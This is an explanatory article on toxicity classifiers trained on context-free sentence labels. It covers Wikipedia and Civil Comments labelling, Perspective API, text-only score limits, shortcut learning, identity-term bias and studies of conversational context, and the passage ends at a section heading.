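# Toxicity classifiers trained on sentence-level labels: missing context, unknown intent and the effect of added text

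## What is a toxicity classifier, and how are its training labels made?

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely people are to call a piece of text toxic. News sites and forums use these programs to sort comments for their moderators. Researchers use them to measure how civil online discussion is, and companies that build language models use them to clean training data and grade the models' output. Most of this work defines a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) takes this definition from earlier research on Wikipedia.

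Developers build a toxicity classifier from labelled examples rather than handwritten rules. They collect comments, pay people (raters) to judge them, and fit a statistical model that predicts the raters' judgements from the words. Each judgement is usually a sentence-level label, which applies to a whole sentence or short comment and marks neither the offending words nor the situation. Raters usually see only the comment, without its context: the earlier messages, the speaker, the person addressed, the purpose and the norms of the forum. A classifier built this way can go wrong because it relies on the wrong cues in the text, or because the text lacks information needed for a correct judgement. Better training may fix the first problem, but it cannot supply context that neither the raters nor the model had.

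### From a talk page to a data set

Pavlopoulos and colleagues quote the reply "Great argument!" from a Wikipedia talk page, the discussion page for an article or user account. The reply reads as praise on its own, but it is more likely to be sarcastic because it answered a comment, called the parent comment, in which someone was called inherently stupid.

A reply like this is separated from its thread early in building a classifier. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, of the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, describe the steps for Wikipedia in *Ex Machina* (2016). They compared successive versions of the talk pages from 2004 to 2015 and treated the text each edit added as one comment, so they also captured attacks that someone had since deleted. After removing formatting and most automatic messages, they had 63 million comments, each consisting only of its own text.

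The team could not pay people to judge all of them, so it drew 37,611 at random. Only 0.9% of these were personal attacks, too few to train on. The team then added 78,126 comments written by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, all from around the time of the block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. At least ten workers on the crowdsourcing platform Crowdflower judged each of the 115,737 comments, giving well over a million judgements. Workers had to pass a ten-question test, and the team dropped anyone whose accuracy on test questions fell below 70%.

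Workers judged whether the comment contained a personal attack or harassment, which is a narrower category than toxicity. They could answer that the attack targeted the recipient or a third party, that the comment reported or quoted an attack, that the attack was of some other kind, or that there was none. The option for quotation reflects what philosophers call the use-mention distinction, here the difference between insulting someone and repeating an insult to complain about it. Wulczyn and colleagues collected that answer but did not use it. Their labels recorded only attack or no attack, so one editor's insult and another editor's report of it could receive the same label.

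Workers often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.45, about the same as in similar studies.

### Civil Comments and the vanishing "hard to say"

The other standard source is Civil Comments, an archive of about two million comments that readers posted on independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released labels for 1.8 million of them in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). Each rater chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", and 8% of the comments were labelled toxic. For 450,000 comments, raters also recorded which identities, such as religions or sexual orientations, the text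 referred to.

VentureBeat reported in *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* that almost 9,000 people rated the comments. Most comments had between three and ten raters, and a few had thousands. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, note that the raters saw each comment without the comment it replied to, and that 66% of the comments have four raters. Four is rather few, since a single changed vote moves the result by a quarter. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025), who relabelled 1,983 posts from an earlier Jigsaw data set, found that five judgements per post were enough to capture meaningful disagreement.

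The instructions did let raters report that context was missing. Jigsaw's rating template, which Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) reused for their own study and printed in full in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, includes an unsure answer for a comment that "could be interpreted as toxic depending on the context". But both common rules for combining votes count an unsure answer the same as a vote for "not toxic". Yue and Vance count a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic. The data set itself stores the fraction of raters who assigned the label, according to Hugging Face's *Civil Comments* page. If all four raters had answered "hard to say" to "Great argument!", it would have entered the data with a toxicity of zero.

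Raters also struggle with cases that the instructions do not settle. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), people judging machine-written text under similarly open instructions were unsure whether to count sarcasm, neutral reporting on war or crime, or toxic text quoted in order to disagree with it.

The labels also depend on who the raters are. Goyal and colleagues had three groups of Americans rate 25,500 Civil Comments: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and raters who were neither. Each group gave every comment five ratings on a four-step scale. The LGBTQ group's average differed from the "neither" group's by at least one step on 12.5% of comments. Of those comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with 49% of the comments on which the two averages matched. The disagreements ran in both directions, and the LGBTQ group was only slightly more likely overall to call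 a comment toxic. Random variation in averages of five ratings must explain some of the differences, but it less easily explains why they were more common on comments that mentioned an identity.

### Fitting a model to the votes

Suppose seven of ten raters call a comment an attack. Developers can record the majority verdict, a 1, or the fraction, 0.7. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both. In either case the model gives the comment a score *p* between 0 and 1, and the fitting procedure charges a penalty, the cross-entropy, for its distance from the recorded value *y*:

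−[ *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) ]

Training adjusts the weights the model gives to features of the text, here words or strings of up to five characters, to minimize the total penalty over all the training comments. If a comment's label *y* is 0.7, the penalty is smallest when the model's prediction *p* is also 0.7. If the label is 1, the penalty keeps shrinking as *p* approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though three people in ten disagreed with that label.

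Training on fractions instead of majority labels raised the rank correlation between scores and vote shares from 0.59 to 0.68 for one of the models, and it also slightly improved predictions of the majority verdict. A score from a model trained on fractions estimates the share of raters who would object, rather than the chance that most of them would.

The formula uses only the text and the votes, so even a perfectly fitted model would score "Great argument!" by how people judge those two words alone, without accounting for the insult that preceded them.

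### Scores, thresholds and errors

A site acts on scores by picking a threshold and flagging every comment that scores above it. The invented counts below show the results at two possible thresholds for 1,000 comments, 80 of which raters called toxic.

| Threshold | Toxic, flagged | Toxic, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 880 | 0.67 |
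| 0.8 | 36 | 44 | 4 | 916 | 0.60 |

A false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier flags. The lower threshold produces 40 of them, or 4.3% of the 920 harmless comments. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic (60 of 100), and recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags (60 of 80). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is more informative than the share of correct decisions, because a program that flagged nothing would be right about 920 of these 1,000 comments but have an F1 of zero. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes nine tenths of the false positives but misses more than half of the toxic comments.

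AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. Borkan and colleagues define it as the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 80 × 920 = 73,600 pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment. If the toxic comment scores higher in 69,920 of them, the AUC is 0.95.

When toxic comments are rare, many of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if its AUC is high. The Wikipedia classifier had an AUC of about 0.97, somewhat better than the pooled votes of three raters. Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425 so that the number of false positives would equal the number of missed attacks. At that threshold, precision and recall were both 0.63 and the false-positive rate was 0.34%. In 100,000 random comments containing 900 attacks, the classifier would find about 570 attacks, miss about 330, and wrongly flag about 330 harmless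 comments.

All these measures assume the raters' labels are correct. If raters marked a sarcastic reply as harmless because they never saw the thread, a classifier that scores it as harmless is counted as correct.

### Perspective API

In 2017, Jigsaw turned this work into a public service called Perspective API. An API lets other programs send requests to a service. Approved users could send Perspective a comment and get a toxicity score back within about a tenth of a second, for free. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. It eventually covered 18 languages, though it scored only the opening of a long text. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) covers the service's history.

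Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic literature and found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for comparison with other classifiers, 61 to grade or probe language models, 50 to study online discussion, and 29 to filter training data. The remaining 18 were critiques. In the 140 papers that graded or probed models, studied discussion or filtered data, Perspective was the measuring instrument, so its mistakes passed into the findings. If a company uses Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model, the classifier's mistakes affect the model and the test won't detect them.

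The public definition of toxicity makes what was measured seem clearer than it was. Under that definition, a comment has to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the raters' instructions joined the two conditions with an "or". The template that Goyal and colleagues printed supports this. It defines a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful, unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave or give up on sharing their view. A rater working through a long list will probably tick "toxic" for rudeness alone, although "otherwise" could be read as making rudeness just one way of driving people away, which would bring the two versions closer together. Raters also cannot observe whether anyone leaves, and the assumption that people do is in doubt. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing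 toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time that people spent there.

The score is also easy to misread. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix found on no real forum. Suppose 0.7 is the correct probability of toxicity in that collection. On a site where 8% of comments are toxic, the odds for the same comment become 7/3 × 8/92, or about 0.2, which is a probability of only 17%. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) follows a common interpretation, in which 0.7 means that seven in ten people would find the comment toxic. That interpretation would suit a model trained on vote fractions whose scores had not been rescaled.

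Jigsaw also retrained the model repeatedly and did not announce every change. Retraining made sense because slurs and coded language evolve, but users could not request an older version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them in a toxic way. Perspective had scored 21,744 of the openings as toxic by 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023. The team also rescored the stored outputs of 37 language models from HELM, a widely used benchmark. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place on the benchmark's main toxicity measure, although its outputs were the same. Researchers who compared their own new scores with older published ones could therefore report progress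 that came partly from changes to Perspective.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Jigsaw offers no help with migration. Researchers are already turning to large language models for the same job. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed baseline for later work, but after the closure nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore an old data set or check a published result.

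### Why raters saw the text alone

Labelling comments in isolation is cheaper and faster than labelling them in context, because showing the conversation gives every rater at least one more text to read per judgement. Even with crowd workers, Wulczyn and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to label a large collection in full. Raters may also ignore the context. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed raters all the earlier comments in a thread, the raters tended to ignore them, so the team showed only the parent comment and the title of the discussion, and added a question about the parent to make sure that raters looked at it. Of the ten public data sets that the team listed in 2020, seven were labelled by raters who had seen no context.

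Wulczyn and colleagues left out the commenter's past behaviour and the surrounding discussion partly for users' convenience. They wanted a Wikipedia editor or a journalist to be able to test the model by typing in sentences, and they wanted it to work on sites other than Wikipedia.

A classifier that takes only text as input doesn't need personal data. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to accept information about who is speaking, who is the target and what came before, and to report when that information is missing. They concede that this would require holding more personal data about speakers and targets, many of whom belong to the groups least able to bear the risk.

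## What can a classifier learn from labels on isolated text?

A classifier whose only input is a comment's text would make mistakes even with unlimited training comments, a model flexible enough to fit any pattern, and raters who knew the full conversation behind every comment. People use the same words in different situations, and the classifier has to give those words the same score every time.

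### The best possible text-only score

Call the text *x* and the situation *s*, which stands for the earlier messages, the speaker, the addressee and the rest of the context. The score that minimizes the training penalty is the share of all uses of the text that are toxic:

*p*(*x*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *x*) × P(toxic | *x*, *s*)

The first factor is the share of the text's uses that occur in situation *s*. The second is the share of those uses that people who know the situation would call toxic. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses a formula of the same form for data that come from a mixture of hidden "environments".

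Take the reply "Nice work, as always." The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 uses of it.

| Situation | Uses | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something went well | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| The addressee made a mistake | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Unclear what the reply refers to | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| All situations | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

The formula gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.30. At a threshold of 0.5, the ideal text-only model passes all 1,000 replies, including the 300 toxic ones. At a threshold below 0.30, it flags all 1,000, including the 700 harmless ones. No threshold does better, because every copy of the sentence gets the same score. A model that also had the situation as input could flag only the replies to a mistake. It would catch 240 of the 300 toxic replies, miss the other 60 and wrongly flag 60 harmless ones, making 120 errors instead of 300. Some errors remain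 because three rough categories do not capture everything that matters about a situation.

More data of the same kind makes a model's estimate of the sentence's toxic share more accurate, but it does not reduce the uncertainty about each label. With 100 labelled copies of the sentence, the estimate would typically differ from 0.30 by about five percentage points, and with 10,000 copies by about half a point. Marty and colleagues split the average penalty into two parts. The first measures how far the model's scores are from the true probabilities, and more data can shrink it towards zero. The second is the entropy of the labels, which is the uncertainty that remains when the model has the probabilities exactly right. For a sentence that is toxic in 30% of its uses, the entropy is 0.88 bits per label, not far below the 1 bit of a coin toss.

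A score of 0.30 can still be useful, because a site could send such comments to a moderator who can open the thread. But the score may mean that the sentence is toxic in 30% of its uses, or that the training data held little like it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, since it comes from the link between input and outcome, and the second epistemic, since it comes from not knowing the right model. They point out that an ordinary probability blends the two. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about the coin would both give heads a probability of one half. Reading the thread would help a moderator with either kind of uncertainty, but more labelled comments would help the model only if the uncertainty is epistemic.

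The best score also differs between forums. On a more hostile site, 70% of the uses of "Nice work, as always" might answer a mistake, 20% follow a success and 10% be unclear. Even if people there judged each situation exactly as people on the first site do, *p*(*x*) would be 0.60, and the ideal model would flag every use. A model trained on the first site would still give the sentence 0.30. Perspective had this limitation by design. Hartmann and colleagues note that it returned the same score for a text whatever the norms of the place where someone posted it.

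How much a site loses depends on how many of its comments are like this one. A direct threat is toxic in nearly every situation, so its *p*(*x*) is close to 1 and the conversation adds little. Long comments often make their situation clear, for instance by quoting the message they answer. Short replies are harder to classify. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give the example of "nope, I don't think so", which seems bland until you learn that it answers the question "might it be that I am sincere?"

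### When the raters did not see the conversation either

The raters for the Wikipedia and Civil Comments data saw only the text, which causes a second loss. Write *L* for the label. A rater who sees only *x* can be influenced by the situation only as far as the text reveals it, so

P(*L* = toxic | *x*, *s*) = P(*L* = toxic | *x*) = *q*(*x*)

Given the text, the label is statistically independent of the situation. The quantity *q*(*x*) is how often people object to the text when they see it alone, and it may be far from *p*(*x*). Most raters who saw "Nice work, as always" by itself would probably imagine the friendly use. If 2% of raters called it toxic, the label would be toxic 2% of the time whether the text followed a success, followed a mistake, or had an unclear reference.

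A model that sees the whole conversation but is trained on those labels gets the lowest penalty by scoring the sentence 0.02 regardless of the conversation. Training would even push the model away from the right answer. If it recognized the sarcasm in a reply to a mistake and scored the sentence 0.8, the cross-entropy penalty against a "not toxic" label would be 1.61, compared with 0.02 for a score of 0.02.

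What a model can learn therefore depends both on what the raters saw and on what the model has as input.

| Raters saw | Model's input | Best score the model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Text alone | *q*(*x*) |
| Text alone | Text and conversation | *q*(*x*) |
| Text and conversation | Text alone | *p*(*x*) |
| Text and conversation | Text and conversation | P(toxic \| *x*, *s*) |

None of the public data sets that Pavlopoulos and colleagues listed supported the combination in the last row, not even the three labelled in context. Moderators of the Greek site Gazzetta saw the thread when they judged comments, but the released data left it out. A set of 1,528 comments on Fox News articles lacked the information needed to link replies to the comments they answered. Raters of an Arabic set from Aljazeera.net saw the article's title but no earlier comments.

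The independence argument applies strictly only to a model that already has *q*(*x*) right for every text, and real models do not. If a reply contains an unfamiliar word, a heated thread makes it more likely that the word is an insult, so the conversation could improve predictions even of labels from raters who never saw it. The gain would come from a better guess about the text, not from learning that praise after a mistake is often sarcastic. A small improvement on such labels after adding parent comments to a model's input therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to judge comments in context.

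Labels made in context can also teach a classifier little about context if few of the labelled comments depend on it. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, observe that context-dependent comments are rare in existing data sets, so they expect classifiers trained on those sets to disregard context.

### Shortcuts

Real models also fall short of *q*(*x*), because many different rules fit the same training comments and training may find a poor one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In one example, a network trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token in the picture, and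 combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. It performed surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in nested sets. The largest contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as flagging each comment that contains "the". The next contains only the rules that give the right answers on the training data, including memorizing the training comments. A smaller set contains the rules that also work on new examples from the same source. The smallest contains the intended solution, which keeps working when the source changes. A shortcut is a rule that works on new examples from the same source but fails on examples from elsewhere.

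Their toy experiment shows why an ordinary test misses the problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position, and nothing in the pictures indicated which rule people had in mind. The network learned position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes.

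Testing a toxicity classifier on comments held back from the training data doesn't show whether it relies on a list of suspicious words. Those comments come from the same sites and were labeled by the same pool of raters, so a classifier that used such a list could still get a high AUC.

### Why training tends to find simple rules

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to the model's architecture, the data, the penalty and the method of adjusting the weights. The cross-entropy penalty contributes because it leaves little to correct once a simple rule gets the training examples right. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting the weights, repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and changes the weights slightly to reduce the penalty on that batch. It tends to find simple rules first.

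Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how strong this tendency can be. They made images by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. After training networks on these images, they shuffled the digits among the images, which reduced performance to chance. Shuffling the photographs instead made no difference, so the networks had not used the photographs at all. In another artificial dataset, a network could be right at most 95% of the time using the simple feature and always right using the complex ones, but the networks still relied on the simple feature alone.

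*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a two-layer network can learn a shortcut instead of the true rule. In its data, the correct label depends on two inputs together, and neither predicts it alone. A third input matches the label in most examples but has no real connection to it. The network learns this third input exponentially fast and soon classifies most examples with confidence. Those examples then cause little further change in the network, and the true rule stays suppressed. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0% on the others. This happens even with roughly enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

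The theorem assumes that exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, the network eventually also learns the true rule but retains the shortcut. Comment data are probably closer to this milder case, since most words that are common in toxic comments also appear in many harmless ones.

Whether more data helps against a shortcut depends on how often the shortcut fails in that data. Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression: the best rule is the one that minimizes the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. With *N* comments, the part of the total that differs between rules is

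bits to describe the rule + *N* × extra bits per comment

Suppose a word list takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a more robust rule that weighs words in combination takes 21,000 but saves 0.02 bits per comment in describing the labels. The robust rule gives a shorter total description only after 20,000 ÷ 0.02 = 1,000,000 comments. If the cases that separate the two rules were half as common, it would save 0.01 bits per comment and need two million comments. If the rules agreed on every training comment, no amount of data would favour the robust rule. This helps explain why Geirhos and colleagues find that larger data sets rarely remove shortcuts, even though Marty and colleagues saw networks abandon simple cues as data grew in tests on coloured handwritten digits. With still more data, the theory predicts that a model can abandon the robust rule for complicated cues peculiar to its data source.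 The entropy of the labels adds the same number of bits to every rule's total, so it doesn't affect which rule wins.

How strongly a network favors simple rules depends on the training set-up. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit of a network, could steer the network towards either half of images like the stacked ones, although with enough training it came to rely mainly on the digits. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a training method that learns different features at a more even pace. Networks were trained to recognize digits in images where a single pixel also revealed the label. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. All these experiments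 used images or artificial data, so they support a general tendency but are little guide to its strength in a toxicity classifier.

### Should a single word decide?

The simplest features of a text are its individual words. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in any task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label. The word "amazing" in a film review may be negated, or used sarcastically or metaphorically, so a competent reader would not judge the review by that word alone. If there are two labels, each should be equally likely given any one word. Gardner and colleagues call tasks that meet this condition competency problems, and regard every correlation between a single word and a label in these tasks as spurious.

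Real data sets break the condition because the people who make them have habits. Gardner and colleagues model this with a collector who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source but discards some of those that pair "amazing" with a negative label. If the collector discards half of them, 200 examples with the word are reduced to 100 positive and 50 negative ones, so two thirds of those left are positive. In general, if the collector discards a fraction *r*, the positive share is 1/(2 − *r*). Collecting more examples in the same way gives a more precise estimate of this share but doesn't bring it closer to one half.

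They propose a standard statistical test for finding such words:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of examples with the word, *p̂* is the share of them that have the label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. For toxicity, the natural choice of *p*₀ is the overall rate of toxic comments. If that rate is 8% and a word occurs in 400 comments, 20% of them toxic, the denominator is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400), or about 0.0136, and *z* is (0.20 − 0.08) / 0.0136, or about 8.8.

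Testing thousands of words will produce some large values of *z* by chance. Gardner and colleagues allow for this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted 1% risk of a false alarm by the number of words tested. For the 28,000 words in one of their data sets, *z* has to exceed about 5, and 8.8 is well above that. The result depends heavily on *n*. If the word occurred in only 40 comments, the same 20% would give a *z* of 2.8, which is below the threshold. A word that occurred in 40,000 comments would reach 7.4 even if only 9% of them were toxic. Large data sets therefore contain many words with a slight but detectable link to the label.

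Models learn these slight links too. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Its suspicious words include ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near". Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single words with no other text, and compared the 50 words with the highest *z* for each label with the 50 lowest. The model's average probability for the label was between 8 and 15 percentage points higher for the high-*z* words. On a data set about a hundredth the size, a similar model showed a difference of only 2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that single words are very unnatural inputs. A model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

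Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the condition is almost impossible to meet. Even in a toy language of sentences like "the pizza was delicious", for no word to be informative, reviewers would have to like every dish equally and use negation as often in praise as in complaint, and good and bad adjectives would have to be balanced. Larger grammars would require more such coincidences. Eisenstein separates two kinds of correlation. "Pizza" may be correlated with praise because reviewers happen to like pizza, but replacing it with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged. "Amazing" is correlated with praise because of what it means, and replacing it with "greasy" reverses the sentiment. The first kind is more likely to break down on new data. Counting words can't distinguish the two, so someone who understands the task has to decide.

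Eisenstein's view fits toxicity better. Both "idiot" and "gay" might fail the statistical test in a collection of comments. Changing "idiot" to "expert" in "you are an idiot" changes the correct label, while changing "gay" to "tall" in "I am a gay man" does not. A data set in which "idiot" was no more toxic than the average word would not resemble real discussion, and moderators would want a classifier to treat the word as evidence of toxicity. Gardner and colleagues similarly accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the aim is only to classify film reviews accurately. Their test is a good way to find candidate words, but it cannot show which of them are harmful to rely on.

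### The case of "I am a gay man"

A classifier can learn to treat identity terms as signs of toxicity, a well-known shortcut in toxicity detection. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that Jigsaw's early models gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The training data were 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. The team compared how often 51 identity terms appeared in toxic comments and in comments overall. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall and "homosexual" four times, whereas "atheist" and "feminist" were almost equally common in both.

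In the team's test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, these figures imply that roughly 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), or about 370 of 640, with a *z* statistic of about 41. A model that judged comments by this word alone would score every comment containing it above a threshold of 0.5. It would be right more often than not on Wikipedia data, so training could produce such a rule.

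To measure the bias, the team wrote templates, some harmless ("I am a [identity] person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all [identity]"), and filled them with the identity terms. This produced 77,000 phrases, half of them toxic. An unbiased classifier should make errors at the same rate whichever term fills the slot. The team added up the gaps between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate.

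They then tried to repair the model by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms, enough to bring each term's share of toxic examples into line with the rest of the data. They balanced the shares separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages added instead. They trained every version ten times.

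| Model | AUC, ordinary test comments | AUC, template phrases | Sum of false-positive gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 |
| Random passages added | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 |
| Balancing passages added | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 |

Adding the balancing passages reduced the false-positive gaps by 29%. Adding random passages did not reduce them, so the improvement came from the words in the balancing passages rather than from the extra data. The three models scored almost the same on the ordinary test, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to prefer the model trained with the balancing passages.

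Testing each group separately can also hide the bias. Dixon and colleagues constructed an example with comments about tall, average and short people, in which the model gives all comments about short people higher scores. Within each group, the toxic comments still mostly score above the harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93 for all three. When the comments are pooled, the AUC drops to 0.79 because harmless comments about short people outscore toxic comments about the others.

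The repair left more than two thirds of the gap. It covers only terms that someone has thought to list, and short template phrases are a crude substitute for real comments. Later training methods aim to reduce reliance on shortcuts more generally. Still, the experiment shows that the original model could have done better with the input it had, because Dixon and colleagues changed only the mix of training texts and added no speakers, threads or forum norms.

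### A wrong rule, or no better rule

Classifiers make different kinds of errors on "I am a gay man" and "Nice work, as always". A careful person who saw only the first sentence would know that it is harmless, so a model that flags it has learned a wrong rule when a better one was available. The same person could not tell whether the second sentence was sarcastic. No rule that uses only the text can classify it correctly in every situation, so the smallest of Geirhos and colleagues' nested sets of decision rules, the one for the intended solution, is empty.

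A classifier can wrongly flag a comment because it learned a shortcut or because it lacks context. If it flags "He called me an idiot and I'd like an apology", it has relied on the word "idiot", even though the text shows that the writer is reporting an insult. If it flags a comment that consists only of "You idiot", posted because a moderator had asked what the deleted message said, it has made a reasonable guess from the text. More varied training comments might fix the first error, but fixing the second requires raters who see the moderator's question and a model that has it as input.

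Adding a feature to a model's input can turn uncertainty that no amount of data could remove into uncertainty that more data can remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two groups of points that overlap when measured on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. The added feature also makes the model harder to fit, so it needs more examples. If a toxicity classifier's input included the conversation, and the raters who labelled the comments had seen it too, the classifier could learn a better rule for "Nice work, as always". It could also learn new shortcuts, such as scoring every reply to a toxic comment as toxic.

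## How often does the conversation change the judgement, and does showing it help classifiers?

Researchers have measured how often context matters by having people judge the same comments with and without the earlier messages. The yes-or-no toxicity label changes for about one in twenty randomly chosen comments. Most comments in a random sample look harmless in any context, and changes are far more common among comments that somebody considers toxic. Giving classifiers the earlier messages has usually improved their F1 by a few points or not at all.

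### The same comments with and without the parent

Pavlopoulos and colleagues drew 250 random replies of at most 400 characters from Wikipedia talk pages. One group of crowd workers saw only the reply. A separate group also saw the parent comment and the discussion title. Three people from each group judged each reply, and the team rounded each group's average to toxic or not toxic.

| | Toxic with parent | Harmless with parent | Total |
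|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic alone | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Harmless alone | 9 | 230 | 239 |
| Total | 16 | 234 | 250 |

Thirteen labels changed, nine to toxic and four to harmless. In one of the four, an editor asked whether something meant "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" This looks like abuse without the parent comment, in which another editor worries about how people might interpret a flame on a gay pride emblem.

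The 13 changes are 5.2% of all 250 comments, but 65% of the 20 that at least one group called toxic. The first rate is low largely because it includes 230 comments that both groups agreed were harmless. Few people would expect a thread to change the verdict on a remark about formatting, for example. The 5.2% figure is useful to a site that wants to know how many of its comments need a second look, while the 65% figure is more relevant to a moderator deciding whether to trust a toxic label.

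Both figures include changes that occur by chance, not because of context, since each panel has only three raters. If a share *q* of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, a majority of three does so with probability *m* = 3*q*² − 2*q*³, and two separate panels disagree with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*). For *q* = 0.3, *m* is 0.216 and the panels disagree 34% of the time. If 38 of the 250 comments had *q* = 0.3, we would expect about 13 changes even if the parent comment had no effect. Nobody judged the comments twice under the same condition, so there is no measured error rate to subtract.

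The direction of the changes could also be due to chance. Nine of the 13 changed labels went from harmless to toxic, and if both directions were equally likely, nine or more would do so 13% of the time. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that the rise in the toxic share, from 4.4% to 6.4%, is significant at the 1% level, but their test treats the two groups' judgements as separate samples and does not compare them comment by comment.

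The team's larger data set gives stronger evidence of an effect. Workers judged 10,000 random comments alone and another 10,000 with the parent comment and title. They found 59 toxic comments in the first set (0.6%) and 151 in the second (1.5%), a gap much too large to come from chance in sampling the comments. Because the two sets contain different comments, they show the net effect but not how many labels would have changed. The workers who saw the parent also had to say whether it was more or less toxic than the reply, and that question may have made them more alert to toxicity.

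The choice of raters may affect the judgement more than the parent comment does. The 250 comments came from the same source as the larger sets, under the same length limits, yet raters who saw them alone called 11 of them (4.4%) toxic. The rate in the corresponding larger set was 0.6%, which would give only one or two toxic comments in 250. The most likely explanation is that Pavlopoulos and colleagues used a small, closed pool of workers for the 250 comments and a much larger pool for the rest.

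### Predicting which comments depend on context

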